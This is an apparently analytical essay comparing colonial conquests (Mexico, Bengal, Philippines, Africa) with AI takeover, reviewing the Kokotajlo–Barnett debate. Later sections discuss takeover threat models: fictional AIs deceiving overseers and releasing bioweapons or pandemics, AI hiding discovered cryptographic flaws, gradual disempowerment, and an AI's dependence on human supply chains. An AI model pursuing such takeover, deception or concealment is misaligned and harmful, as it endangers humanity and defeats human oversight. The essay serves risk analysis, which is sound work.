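The British East India Company took a large territory in India without an advantage from disease. In June 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, faced the army of Siraj ud-Daula, the ruler of Bengal, at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, about two-thirds of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Most of the opposing army never fought, because Mir Jafar, one of its commanders, had secretly agreed to stand aside in return for the throne. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, backed the plot.

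Mir Jafar then paid the Company enormous sums. After another, much harder victory at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. More than 20 million people lived there, about as many as the highest estimates for central Mexico in 1518. Their taxes paid for a growing army of Indian soldiers, which the Company used to conquer most of the rest of India by the mid-nineteenth century.

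No great epidemic had killed Bengalis and spared the British before Clive's victory in 1757. A famine killed millions in Bengal in 1769–70, but the East India Company was already in control by then. Clive succeeded because the ruler of Bengal had powerful enemies at his own court, and the Company could offer them money, soldiers and an alliance. Cortés had used the Aztecs' enemies in a similar way.

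The East India Company's conquest of Bengal shows that Europeans could conquer a populous society without the help of disease, but not that they could have done so in 1519. By then the Company had traded in Bengal for more than a century and knew its politics well. Its infantry had better weapons and training than Cortés's men, and the Mughal Empire was already breaking up.

### The Spanish Philippines

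The Philippines do not fit neatly with either Mexico or Bengal. Spain began its conquest in 1565 with a few hundred soldiers and took Manila in 1571 with help from Filipino allies. Historians used to assume that the islanders had suffered little from the main epidemic diseases because long trade with China and other parts of Asia had already given them immunity.

Newson rejected this view in a 2009 book and found that the population had fallen heavily. Contact with Asia had brought smallpox to the islands, but most Filipinos lived in small, scattered communities that could not keep the virus circulating, so it died out between outbreaks, as it did in Iceland. Newson also stressed the violence of the conquest and the Spaniards' demands for tribute and labour.

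A society could have known about smallpox for generations and still have had many people susceptible to it. Disease probably gave Spain a moderate advantage in the Philippines, though much of the population decline came after the first conquests. Spain controlled most of the lowlands within a few decades, but the Muslim sultanates of the south and many peoples of the Luzon highlands held out for about three centuries. Spanish settlers remained a tiny minority.

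### Conquest and settlement compared

The table compares these cases with two from earlier sections. It also includes Algeria, which France invaded in 1830, because Algerians and Europeans had most of the same diseases and the coastal climate suited settlers.

| Place | Whom disease favoured | Did Europeans take control? | How long it took | Did settlers become the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
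| Central Mexico | Spaniards | Yes | 2 years (1519–21) | No |
| South-eastern Australia | British | Yes | About 60 years from 1788 | Yes |
| Philippine lowlands | Spaniards, moderately | Yes | A few decades from 1565 | No |
| Goa, Malacca and Hormuz | Neither side by much | Yes, but only the ports | 5 years (1510–15) | No |
| Bengal | Neither side by much | Yes | 8 years (1757–65) | No |
| Algeria | Neither side by much | Yes | 17 years to defeat the main resistance | No |
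| Mutapa Empire, 1570s | Africans | No | Abandoned within a few years | No |
| West Africa | Africans | Yes | About 400 years after the first forts, or 30 once the main conquest began | No |
| Saint-Domingue, 1802–03 | Revolutionaries | No | Lost in under two years | No |

Europeans took control in all three places where disease favoured them, and in four of the six where it did not. An advantage from disease may have made conquest more likely, but Europeans could clearly conquer without it. Settlers became the majority only in Australia, where disease favoured them, so the table fits the idea that unequal vulnerability to disease explains population replacement better than it explains conquest. The advantage was not enough to ensure replacement, since Europeans also had it in Mexico and the Philippines, where settlers did not become the majority.

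Algeria is the most useful test. France wanted settlers there and got them. Disease was a problem at first, with 77 deaths per 1,000 French troops a year in 1837–47, but by 1892 the rate had fallen to 11, according to figures Cohen collected. War, hunger and epidemics greatly reduced the Algerian population during the conquest, but it recovered. By 1954 Algeria had about 1 million Europeans and 8.5 million Muslims. If Algerians had suffered a lasting loss of 90%, as central Mexico did in its first century under Spain, there would have been only 850,000, and Europeans would have been the majority. Most of the Europeans left in 1962, when the country became independent.

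This calculation gives a simple condition for replacement:

S > s × N

Disease helped settlers outnumber Indigenous people by reducing the Indigenous population, but a small population before contact or a large number of settlers can have the same effect, as in New Zealand. Unequal vulnerability to disease mattered most where many settlers came but could not have outnumbered the original population at its full size.

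Disease could also prevent Europeans from replacing other populations. Not Even Past quotes John McNeill's later argument that yellow fever prevented new large-scale European settlement around the Caribbean after the 1640s. The enslaved Africans who became the majority on most of the islands were more likely to survive the fever because many had acquired immunity in childhood.

In South Africa, smallpox devastated the Khoikhoi near Cape Town, and settlers took over much of their land. Farther east, African farmers were more numerous and had had more contact with Old World diseases. White South Africans eventually ruled the whole country but never made up much more than a fifth of its people. Differences in population density could explain this just as well as immunity does, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

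### Why did Africa take so long?

Disease is only one reason Europeans had forts in West Africa for four centuries before they conquered much of the interior. For most of that time they had little need to conquer it. African rulers and merchants sold them gold and captives at the coast, and a European army would have disrupted a trade that was very profitable for both sides. By the 1880s the Atlantic slave trade was over and European governments were competing to claim territory.

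African states could also defend themselves. Many bought muskets through the coastal trade, and for a long time these were not much worse than the guns Europeans carried. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns gave Europeans a much larger advantage in the late nineteenth century. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a 1979 article by Daniel Headrick also emphasised transport, because river steamboats let Europeans travel much farther inland.

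An African state that was strong and well supplied enough could resist European conquest even where malaria did little to hinder the invaders. Ethiopia's highlands are cool and largely free of the disease, so an Italian army faced less danger from fever there than on the West African coast. In 1896 the emperor Menelik II defeated the Italians at Adwa with a very large army, much of it carrying modern rifles. Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years, while Europeans took over far less healthy parts of the continent.

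The table cannot show how much each of these factors contributed. Quinine, steamboats, better guns and stronger motives for conquest all appeared within about half a century, and nine cases are far too few to separate their effects. The cases are not independent either, since the same few European states fought most of these wars and learned from earlier ones. The measured length of a conquest also depends heavily on the starting date. West Africa is the slowest conquest in the table if counted from the first Portuguese fort, but faster than south-eastern Australia if counted from about 1880.

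## Are the conquistadors still a precedent for AI takeover once disease is counted?

Malacca and Bengal are relevant to AI takeover because some writers on the subject use European conquests as evidence of what a small force can do. The most detailed argument of this kind came in February 2020 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Readers soon objected that smallpox had helped the conquistadors.

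### Three conquests and a lesson

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century to a view he had heard from other researchers, that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, a new AI in a single laboratory would be dangerous only if it acquired godlike technology.

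Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men by Kokotajlo's count, 13 horses and a few cannons. Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men, and in Kokotajlo's account he had carried out a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean by 1513. That slightly overstates his progress, since he secured Hormuz only in 1515. All three faced much larger states that they knew rather little about, and had enemies among their own countrymen.

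Kokotajlo attributed the conquistadors' success to better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic skill, and thought neither advantage was overwhelming. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guessed that the Spaniards' additional advantage was experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

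Better targeting software, hacking and propaganda could therefore be enough for an AI to take over, without swarms of tiny robots or the power to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo imagined a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

He warned that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In his account of Mexico, he mentioned smallpox only once, writing that it killed "many on all sides". He also mentioned a plague in Peru.

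### The objection

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. Citing Diamond and Crosby among others, Barnett argued that Europeans conquered the Americas mainly because of the diseases they introduced, and that weapons and strategy contributed relatively little. He pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, once they had quinine, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

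Barnett suggested that even a technologically primitive tribe might take over the world if everyone else was dying of diseases it could survive. If he was right, we can learn very little about technology or cunning from the American conquests.

Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also thought that Africa supported his view. If Europeans had stayed healthy there and still failed to conquer it, their weapons and cunning would look inadequate and their American victories would look like luck, but a failure caused by fevers would not count against his explanation. The logic is sound, but the delay in conquering Africa also had other causes, and both men gave disease too much credit for it.

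### The 90% argument

Kokotajlo's main reply was arithmetical. If an empire has 10,000 people for every invader and disease kills 90% of its people, the invaders are still outnumbered 1,000 to 1. Invaders who win anyway must have some other large advantage, so disease cannot be most of the explanation.

Barnett answered that a society that has just lost 90% of its people is much weaker than a healthy society a tenth of its original size, because its chain of command has collapsed and it hardly counts as a civilisation any more. He could imagine an Inca expedition capturing Madrid if 90% of the Spanish had died. Kokotajlo thought the Incas would still have lacked the technology and experience to do so.

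Another reader restated the dispute in numbers, and both men accepted the summary. Kokotajlo thinks a society that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power, while Barnett thinks it loses 99.9% or more, mainly because the survivors can no longer coordinate. A 99.9% loss would cut odds of 10,000 to 1 against the invaders to 10 to 1, which a well-armed force can sometimes overcome.

The two positions fit into one formula:

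effective odds = 10,000 × share of people left × share of coordination left

| People killed | Coordination left | Effective defenders per invader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 100% | 7,000 |
| 30% | 1% | 70 |

Nobody can measure coordination as a percentage, so the formula only shows what each man has to believe. The starting ratio of 10,000 to 1 is also questionable, because it counts civilians on one side and only soldiers on the other. Kokotajlo wrote in the same post that Tenochtitlan had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés landed with. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1, Kokotajlo's assumption reduces them to 100 to 1, which is still remarkable, but Barnett's reduces them to 1 to 1.

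### Had 90% died by then?

Mexico had not lost 90% of its people when the Spaniards took control. The smallpox of 1520 killed perhaps a fifth to a third of central Mexico's population, and even on some of the highest estimates the decline did not reach 90% until about 1570. No reliable figure exists for deaths from disease in Peru before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo noticed the problem during the exchange and suggested that the first epidemics had killed about half. Barnett later used 40% for the Aztecs.

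The lower death toll strengthens Kokotajlo's case. If 30% of the people had died, coordination would have to fall to about 0.14% of its normal level to bring the odds down to 10 to 1. A society with so little coordination could not have defended a besieged city for almost three months, as the Aztecs did after the epidemic.

Barnett had a better argument that does not depend on the 90% figure. He wrote that an invader tends to unite people, while a disease threatens them from within and can turn them against each other, especially when they do not understand its cause. The death toll also understates the harm, because smallpox left some survivors blind or otherwise disabled. Cuitláhuac's death alone may have hurt the Aztecs more than losing several thousand soldiers.

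Kokotajlo replied that the Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans, yet he doubted that it had led to small bands of adventurers taking over European states. This is good evidence that mass death alone does not enable a small force to take over a country. But the Black Death struck neighbouring kingdoms in much the same way, so it gave no invader an advantage. In Mexico, an enemy army was nearby, and its European members were mostly immune.

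### Whose army was it?

Counting the war as Spaniards against everyone else is misleading, because most of Cortés's army was Indigenous. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521, and 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors defended it. Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of the attackers. Without their allies, they would have been outnumbered by between 80 to 1 and 300 to 1. With them, Cortés's army could have been anywhere from outnumbered nearly 4 to 1 to outnumbering the defenders 2.5 to 1.

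Allies also did much of the work. Cortés needed ships to control the lake around the city, and Kokotajlo later came to think they might have been essential. By one account, 40,000 Indigenous labourers spent about seven weeks digging the canal the ships used to reach the lake.

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A newcomer persuades people to obey by looking like a better bet than rival claimants, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. One reader pointed out that this makes a simple ratio of populations the wrong model and that the spread of an epidemic would be a better one, and Kokotajlo agreed.

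Suppose 500 invaders triple the force under their command with every victory. They have 1,500 people after the first victory and 4,500 after the second. They need eight victories to command a majority of a population of 5 million. If disease first kills 90% of that population, they need six, only two fewer. But if they lose more followers than they gain in each battle, their force shrinks, and they fail against 500,000 people just as they would against 5 million.

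In this model, disease matters most if it changes how easily the invaders find allies. Kokotajlo identified this as the crux of his disagreement with Barnett. His best evidence is that Cempoala and Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519, months before smallpox reached the mainland. By then, according to the history Kokotajlo was reading, Cortés's small force had won seven battles against armies 5 to 50 times as large. Such figures come mostly from Spaniards, who had reason to exaggerate, but the early alliances are not in doubt.

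The Aztecs drove Cortés out in June 1520, and he recruited many more towns as allies after smallpox had killed some of their rulers. The epidemic did not create his coalition, but it probably helped him enlarge it.

There is also a limit to how far conquests can grow this way. A reader of the talk asked why nobody has ruled the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires are harder to communicate across and hold together. An AI might handle those problems better, but the conquest of Mexico is no evidence that it would.

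### A caveat added and withdrawn

In response to Barnett and other critics, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. Barnett thought this left very little of the thesis, because countries in complete disarray are obviously easier to conquer and there is no particular reason to expect AI to arrive during a collapse. Kokotajlo replied that the conquistadors had needed only local factions willing to join them, and that ordinary civil wars and rebellions produce such factions all the time.

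He then published predictions, with probabilities, of what he would conclude from reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests. He was 80% confident he would decide that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading the histories, he judged that the chance was definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%. He had also expected, with 60% confidence, to find evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterwards, but he probably found none.

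Kokotajlo later withdrew the caveat, writing that he had since read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct. In a later review of his own post, he called the objection about disease "pretty wrong".

Kokotajlo's reading of Prescott was a weaker test than this suggests. He set the questions and judged the answers himself, and Prescott wrote long before scholars had published many of the Nahuatl sources that McCaa used. One commenter warned him that Prescott's work was old and recommended modern historians such as Matthew Restall. Kokotajlo also argued that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox came. Moctezuma's captivity, which ended with the Spaniards fleeing the city, isn't enough to show that.

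The 10% threshold was also too low to separate the two sides. Suppose Cortés had an 80% chance of winning with smallpox and a 15% chance without it. If the epidemic never turned a victory into a defeat, he would win 80 of 100 such wars, and 65 of those victories would depend on smallpox. Barnett could readily accept that. If the chance without smallpox was 50%, only 30 of the 80 victories would depend on it, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's prediction would be true in both cases.

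He was probably wrong to drop the caveat altogether. Peru had just been through a civil war, the Aztecs had bitter enemies nearby, and Siraj ud-Daula's commander betrayed him at Plassey. "Against a divided opponent" would have been a better qualification than "in times of chaos", because it fits conquests with or without help from disease, and divided opponents are much more common than virgin-soil epidemics.

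### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Barnett and Kokotajlo sometimes disagreed because "cause" can mean several things. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, sufficient if it is enough on its own, and helpful if it makes the outcome more likely, faster or easier. Smallpox could have been very helpful to Cortés without being necessary or sufficient.

It is hard to tell from the outcome alone how much disease contributed to the conquest of the Americas, because the people who brought it also brought steel, horses and experience of conquest. Statisticians call this confounding. The usual remedy is to look for cases in which the possible causes occurred separately.

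Disease was not sufficient for conquest. Hawaiʻi and Fiji had terrible epidemics in the early nineteenth century but no serious foreign invasion, and both stayed independent for decades. Disease was also not necessary for European conquest in general, since it played little part in the fall of Malacca and Bengal. It might still have been necessary in Mexico, because Bengal in 1757 differed too much from Mexico in 1519 to show what would have happened there without disease.

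Even together, disease and Spanish weapons did not guarantee a quick victory. The Maya of Yucatán fought off a Spanish expedition in 1517, two years before Cortés landed. Spain needed about twenty years to conquer the north of the peninsula, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Maya were as vulnerable to smallpox as the Aztecs, but they had no single emperor for the Spaniards to capture.

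Technology is another confounder. One commenter cited a military historian who considered Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies. Others stressed horses, because infantry who have never faced a cavalry charge seldom know how to stop one. Kokotajlo explained that he had meant only that the Spanish advantage looked small on paper, and agreed that its effects were very large. If the advantage was large however it is measured, Mexico is weak evidence that a slightly better AI could take over, even if smallpox made no difference.

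Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his cases. His three conquerors came from one small region within a single generation, and two of them defeated the largest empires in the Americas. Before he had heard of Albuquerque, he also predicted that a third example would exist. This prediction deserves some credit, but he was looking for a success, and a search for failures would have found some too.

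When a listener at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Elsewhere he guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for every success, a success rate of 33–50%. That rate would be frightening if it applied to AI, but it is a guess, and nobody in the exchange made a full list. A full list would have to include the failures of Juan Ponce de León, who died after Native people drove his colonists out of Florida in 1521, and Barreto on the Zambezi. The successes were also not independent, since Pizarro consulted Cortés before setting out for Peru.

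### How recent writers use the conquests

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to attack with technology that people did not know was possible. They compare this surprise to "the Aztecs facing down guns", in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. A review in The Spectator describes the book's Aztecs waiting confidently for the Spaniards, unaware that guns exist.

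Disease does not refute this argument, because guns could have surprised the Aztecs whether or not they won the war. But guns are an odd example to use. As Kokotajlo told his audience, the Spaniards' firearms took two minutes to reload, and the Spaniards fought mostly with swords. Smallpox did far more damage than guns, and nobody in Tenochtitlan could have foreseen it. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that such surprises have "usually happened" when groups with unequal technology met. That historical claim needs more than one example to support it.

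El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, call the comparison with the Aztecs striking but "inadequate". They think a vastly superior intelligence might not fight people, just as people don't fight ants, and could wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their objection isn't about disease, but the epidemics resemble this scenario more than Cortés's battles do, since they killed enormous numbers of people whom the Spaniards would have preferred to keep alive as workers.

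The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has compared a conflict between AI and humanity to guns against sticks. One critic replied that the worst harm to Indigenous peoples came from disease, which neither side intended or understood. The critic prefers a comparison with antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people breed by using a powerful tool carelessly. The reply is fair for Mexico in 1520, but less so for the nineteenth-century epidemics that officials and traders could have limited.

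James Miller's 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical parallels for thirteen risks from superintelligence. Miller credits Cortés's victory to timing, alliances and terror, and does not mention smallpox. He does mention disease in Peru, writing that Pizarro exploited "populations already weakened by disease". He writes that settlers with better technology and organisation devastated Australia's Aboriginal population, but does not mention epidemics there. These omissions make superior organisation look more powerful than it was.

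Some of Miller's other examples avoid the problem of disease. The Normans conquered England in 1066 without any known advantage from it. In 1644 a Chinese general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight a rebel army, and they went on to rule China for more than 250 years. Smallpox was more dangerous to the Manchus than to the Chinese, and in 1661 it killed the first Manchu emperor to reign in Beijing. China is therefore a better precedent than Mexico for the claim that a smaller power can take over a larger one by exploiting its divisions.

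Claire Zabel gives disease more weight in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*. She thinks the Aztecs had little hope of resisting European domination in the long run, even if they had made peace with Cortés, largely because of their "pathogen vulnerability asymmetry". If they had beaten him, they might have gained time to learn about the Europeans and trade with them on better terms, but smallpox would still have ravaged them.

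Zabel also compares the Māori with Aboriginal Australians. She attributes the Māori's somewhat better treatment mainly to their muskets, fortifications and larger forces, and to leaders with whom the British could negotiate. She thinks outcomes were probably worst where a people was vulnerable to disease and the newcomers came from the start to settle or conquer. She also separates two questions that Kokotajlo and Barnett tended to merge in their exchange. Disease may have had only a moderate effect on whether Cortés won in 1521, but a much larger one on whether the Aztecs could ever have regained their independence.

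### Which claims survive

The conquests are still good evidence against the idea Kokotajlo originally targeted, that nobody can take over without starting out stronger than everyone else combined. Clive and Albuquerque beat much larger opponents without an epidemic, and Cortés had assembled a powerful coalition before smallpox arrived. None of them was entirely alone, though. Organisations at home could send Albuquerque and Clive more ships and men, and Kokotajlo concedes that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed their claim to represent a powerful king to get a hearing at all.

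The more dramatic claim, that a few hundred people with modest advantages can seize an entire empire within two or three years, has weaker support. Its main examples are Mexico and Peru. Smallpox probably helped the Spanish a great deal in Mexico, a disease of some kind may have set off the civil war in Peru, and the Spanish technological advantage may not have been modest in either place. In the cases without an epidemic, the winners either took much less, as Albuquerque did, or had prepared for much longer, as the East India Company had.

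Barnett's claim that disease was the main cause may be true of Mexico, but it fails as a general explanation of European conquest. Still, he is right that anyone who argues from a conquest to AI has to work out which advantages produced the victory and whether an AI would have them.

The analogy is weakest for what happens after a takeover. Unequal vulnerability to disease explains depopulation and replacement by settlers better than it explains the loss of political control. With the qualifications above, the fall of the Aztecs is reasonable evidence that a small, capable group can take power. The loss of 90% of Mexico's people is weaker evidence of what a more capable rival does to the losers, because it took at least half a century of new diseases as well as conquest, forced labour and hunger.

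## Could AI have an advantage like the one disease gave colonisers?

Smallpox helped Cortés in 1520 because of five features:

- It harmed one side far more than the other. Most adult Spaniards were immune, and hardly anyone born in Mexico was.
- Nobody steered it.
- It could travel ahead of the newcomers. It had swept through Tenochtitlan before Cortés returned to besiege the city.
- Its victims could not identify the cause or stop the spread.
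- It broke command and food supply. It killed Cuitláhuac and other rulers, and left too few healthy people to make bread.

Few colonial epidemics had all five features. Smallpox reached Hispaniola long after the Spaniards had taken control, and the Cherokee knew enough about contagion to isolate themselves. An AI's advantage might also have only some of these features. The table compares four possibilities. For an AI, travelling ahead means doing damage before it openly tries to take control.

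| Possible advantage | Harms people far more than AI? | Unsteered by the AI? | Travels ahead? | Hard to identify or stop? | Breaks command and food supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that an AI causes | Yes, unless the AI still needs people | No | Yes | Possibly | If severe enough |
| Natural pandemic or war | Pandemic yes, war less so | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only in extreme cases |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Easy to see, perhaps hard to stop | Slowly, if at all |
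| Flaws in shared digital systems | Only if the AI is protected | The flaw yes, an attack no | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly |

### Disease as a weapon

Machines cannot catch human diseases, so a pandemic would be even more one-sided than smallpox was in Mexico. But in the best-known takeover stories, the AI starts the outbreak itself. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the US government trusts a deceptive AI to direct a rapid build-up of robots. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon.

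In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable arranges a pandemic to weaken human control without losing the infrastructure it still depends on. The pandemic kills a tenth of humanity within six months. The survivors rely on copies of Sable for treatment, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation.

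The fictional AIs plan both outbreaks as weapons and choose when to strike, so neither is an unplanned advantage like the epidemic of autumn 1520, which Cortés could not have ordered. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the pandemic for their argument, though. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, describes the story as one of many routes to the same result.

### How much can AI help with biological weapons now?

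Leaders of AI companies worry about pathogens even without an AI takeover. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all of those it asked in private named a fast, silent pathogen as their greatest fear. They mainly feared that a person would use AI to make one before governments and companies had perfected their defences. Axios calls this plausible but not likely.

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real biology laboratory found no clear benefit (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more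 helpful than any single AI model.

With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error.

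AI helped beginners much more with biology on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The two studies suggest that in mid-2025 practical skill was a bigger obstacle for beginners than information. Neither study tested the much stronger models of late 2026, or what a trained team could do with them.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as past the lower threshold but not the higher, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion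 about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In "Fable and Mythos 5.2", the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

Anthropic's precautions suggest that it takes the remaining uncertainty seriously. It launched a widely available model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that the physical obstacles to misuse "still matter, but they are weakening".

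This evidence is mostly about AI helping people. An AI acting for itself would also need access to a laboratory and someone or something to do the work there, so a model that crossed the higher threshold still could not carry out the *AI 2027* plan on its own.

### A crisis the AI did not cause

A natural pandemic is the closest match to the colonial case. Nobody would have planned it, it would kill people without damaging machines, and an AI could exploit it as Pizarro exploited the Inca civil war. A war is a poorer match because it would also destroy power stations and data centres.

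The main difficulty, as Barnett pointed out, is timing. Suppose that a crisis severe enough to help an AI happens at random, about once every fifty years. The chance of at least one in t years is

1 − exp(−t / 50)

That is about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty. An AI that could wait would therefore have a fair chance of an opportunity, but waiting would also give people more time to discover its plans and build rival systems.

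The crisis would also have to be extraordinarily severe. The 1918–19 influenza killed about 3% of the world's population, but most governments kept functioning. A less severe pandemic could still help an AI by making people more willing to hand work over to it. This happens in the Sable story, and a natural pandemic would have much the same effect.

### Losing influence without a takeover

AI could also weaken people without any AI intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies enriched by AI can also use their money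 to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

People might not feel poorer at first. Workers now receive about 60% of US national income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 while the workers' share falls to 6%, they still receive 60 units but have far less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. If necessities tripled in price, those 60 units would buy only a third as much of them.

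Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. These peoples' cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but they have little influence within the states that surround them. Hawaiʻi before 1893 is another useful comparison, because Hawaiians lost much of their land while they still had their own monarchy.

The weakness has a different cause, however: Hawaiʻi had too few workers, whereas in this scenario there are plenty of people but nobody needs their work. The process is also only partly unplanned. No one sets out to disempower humanity, but companies and governments choose to replace workers and could predict some of the consequences. This is closer to the nineteenth-century epidemics that officials could have limited than to the smallpox of 1520.

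Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to conflict and organised resistance. Their scenario has many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that slow it down. Jedlička expects people to react to what they fear AI will do, perhaps long before it can do it, and that reaction could cause upheaval.

The criticism is partly fair, since a society losing its livelihood will probably resist. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that losing economic power would weaken people's ability to use politics and culture to get it back. Jedlička makes a good case that people would fight back, but doesn't show that they would win. Indigenous peoples also resisted colonisation almost everywhere, with very mixed results.

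*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and describes small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. On this account, a crisis that a healthy society would survive could destroy a weakened one, much as smallpox killed more people where hunger had come first.

### Flaws that everyone shares

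Much of the world depends on the same software and encryption methods. A flaw in one of them can leave banks, hospitals and armies vulnerable at once, just as a whole population can lack immunity to a new virus.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased AI models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was real and involved algorithms in current use.

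Nobody planted these weaknesses to help an AI, so in that sense they are an unplanned advantage. But someone would have to exploit a flaw in encryption through a deliberate attack, whereas a virus spreads and kills on its own.

Defenders also had a warning, which the Aztecs never had. The companies told the US government before they told the public, and withheld both their methods and the names of the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so a replacement already exists. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of these standards to the first half of 2027. Organisations that switch more slowly will stay exposed for longer, just as people stay vulnerable to a disease until they are vaccinated.

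An AI would gain an advantage like the Spaniards' immunity only if it had protected its own systems and nobody else knew about the flaw. Without that protection, it would be open to the same attack, since AI systems run on ordinary networks that companies rely on encryption to guard. The December discovery is reassuring because the people testing the models reported it. If a deceptive AI had found the weaknesses first and kept quiet, there might have been no warning.

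### What AI needs from people

AI has a weakness comparable to the Europeans' vulnerability to fevers in West Africa, since it depends on people for power, chips, spare parts and repairs. AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone today would probably destroy itself. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the necessary knowledge is not written down.

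A simple model shows why a deadly pandemic could be bad for such an AI. Suppose its supply chain includes n essential jobs and only k people know how to do each of them. If a pandemic kills a share d of the population at random, the chance that every job still has at least one person who can do it is

(1 − dᵏ)ⁿ

With 100 jobs and five people for each, the results are:

| Share of people killed | Chance that no essential skill disappears |
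|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | Practically zero |

The model is too pessimistic for an AI that can learn the missing skills itself or teach them to survivors. But it suggests that the deadlier the pandemic, the more self-sufficient the AI would have to be beforehand, which is why the robots come before the bioweapon in *AI 2027*.

An AI could practise all these jobs beforehand, but AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI making chips and running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to help until it no longer needed them. One reader objected that the essay overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't try hard enough to solve them from the AI's point of view.

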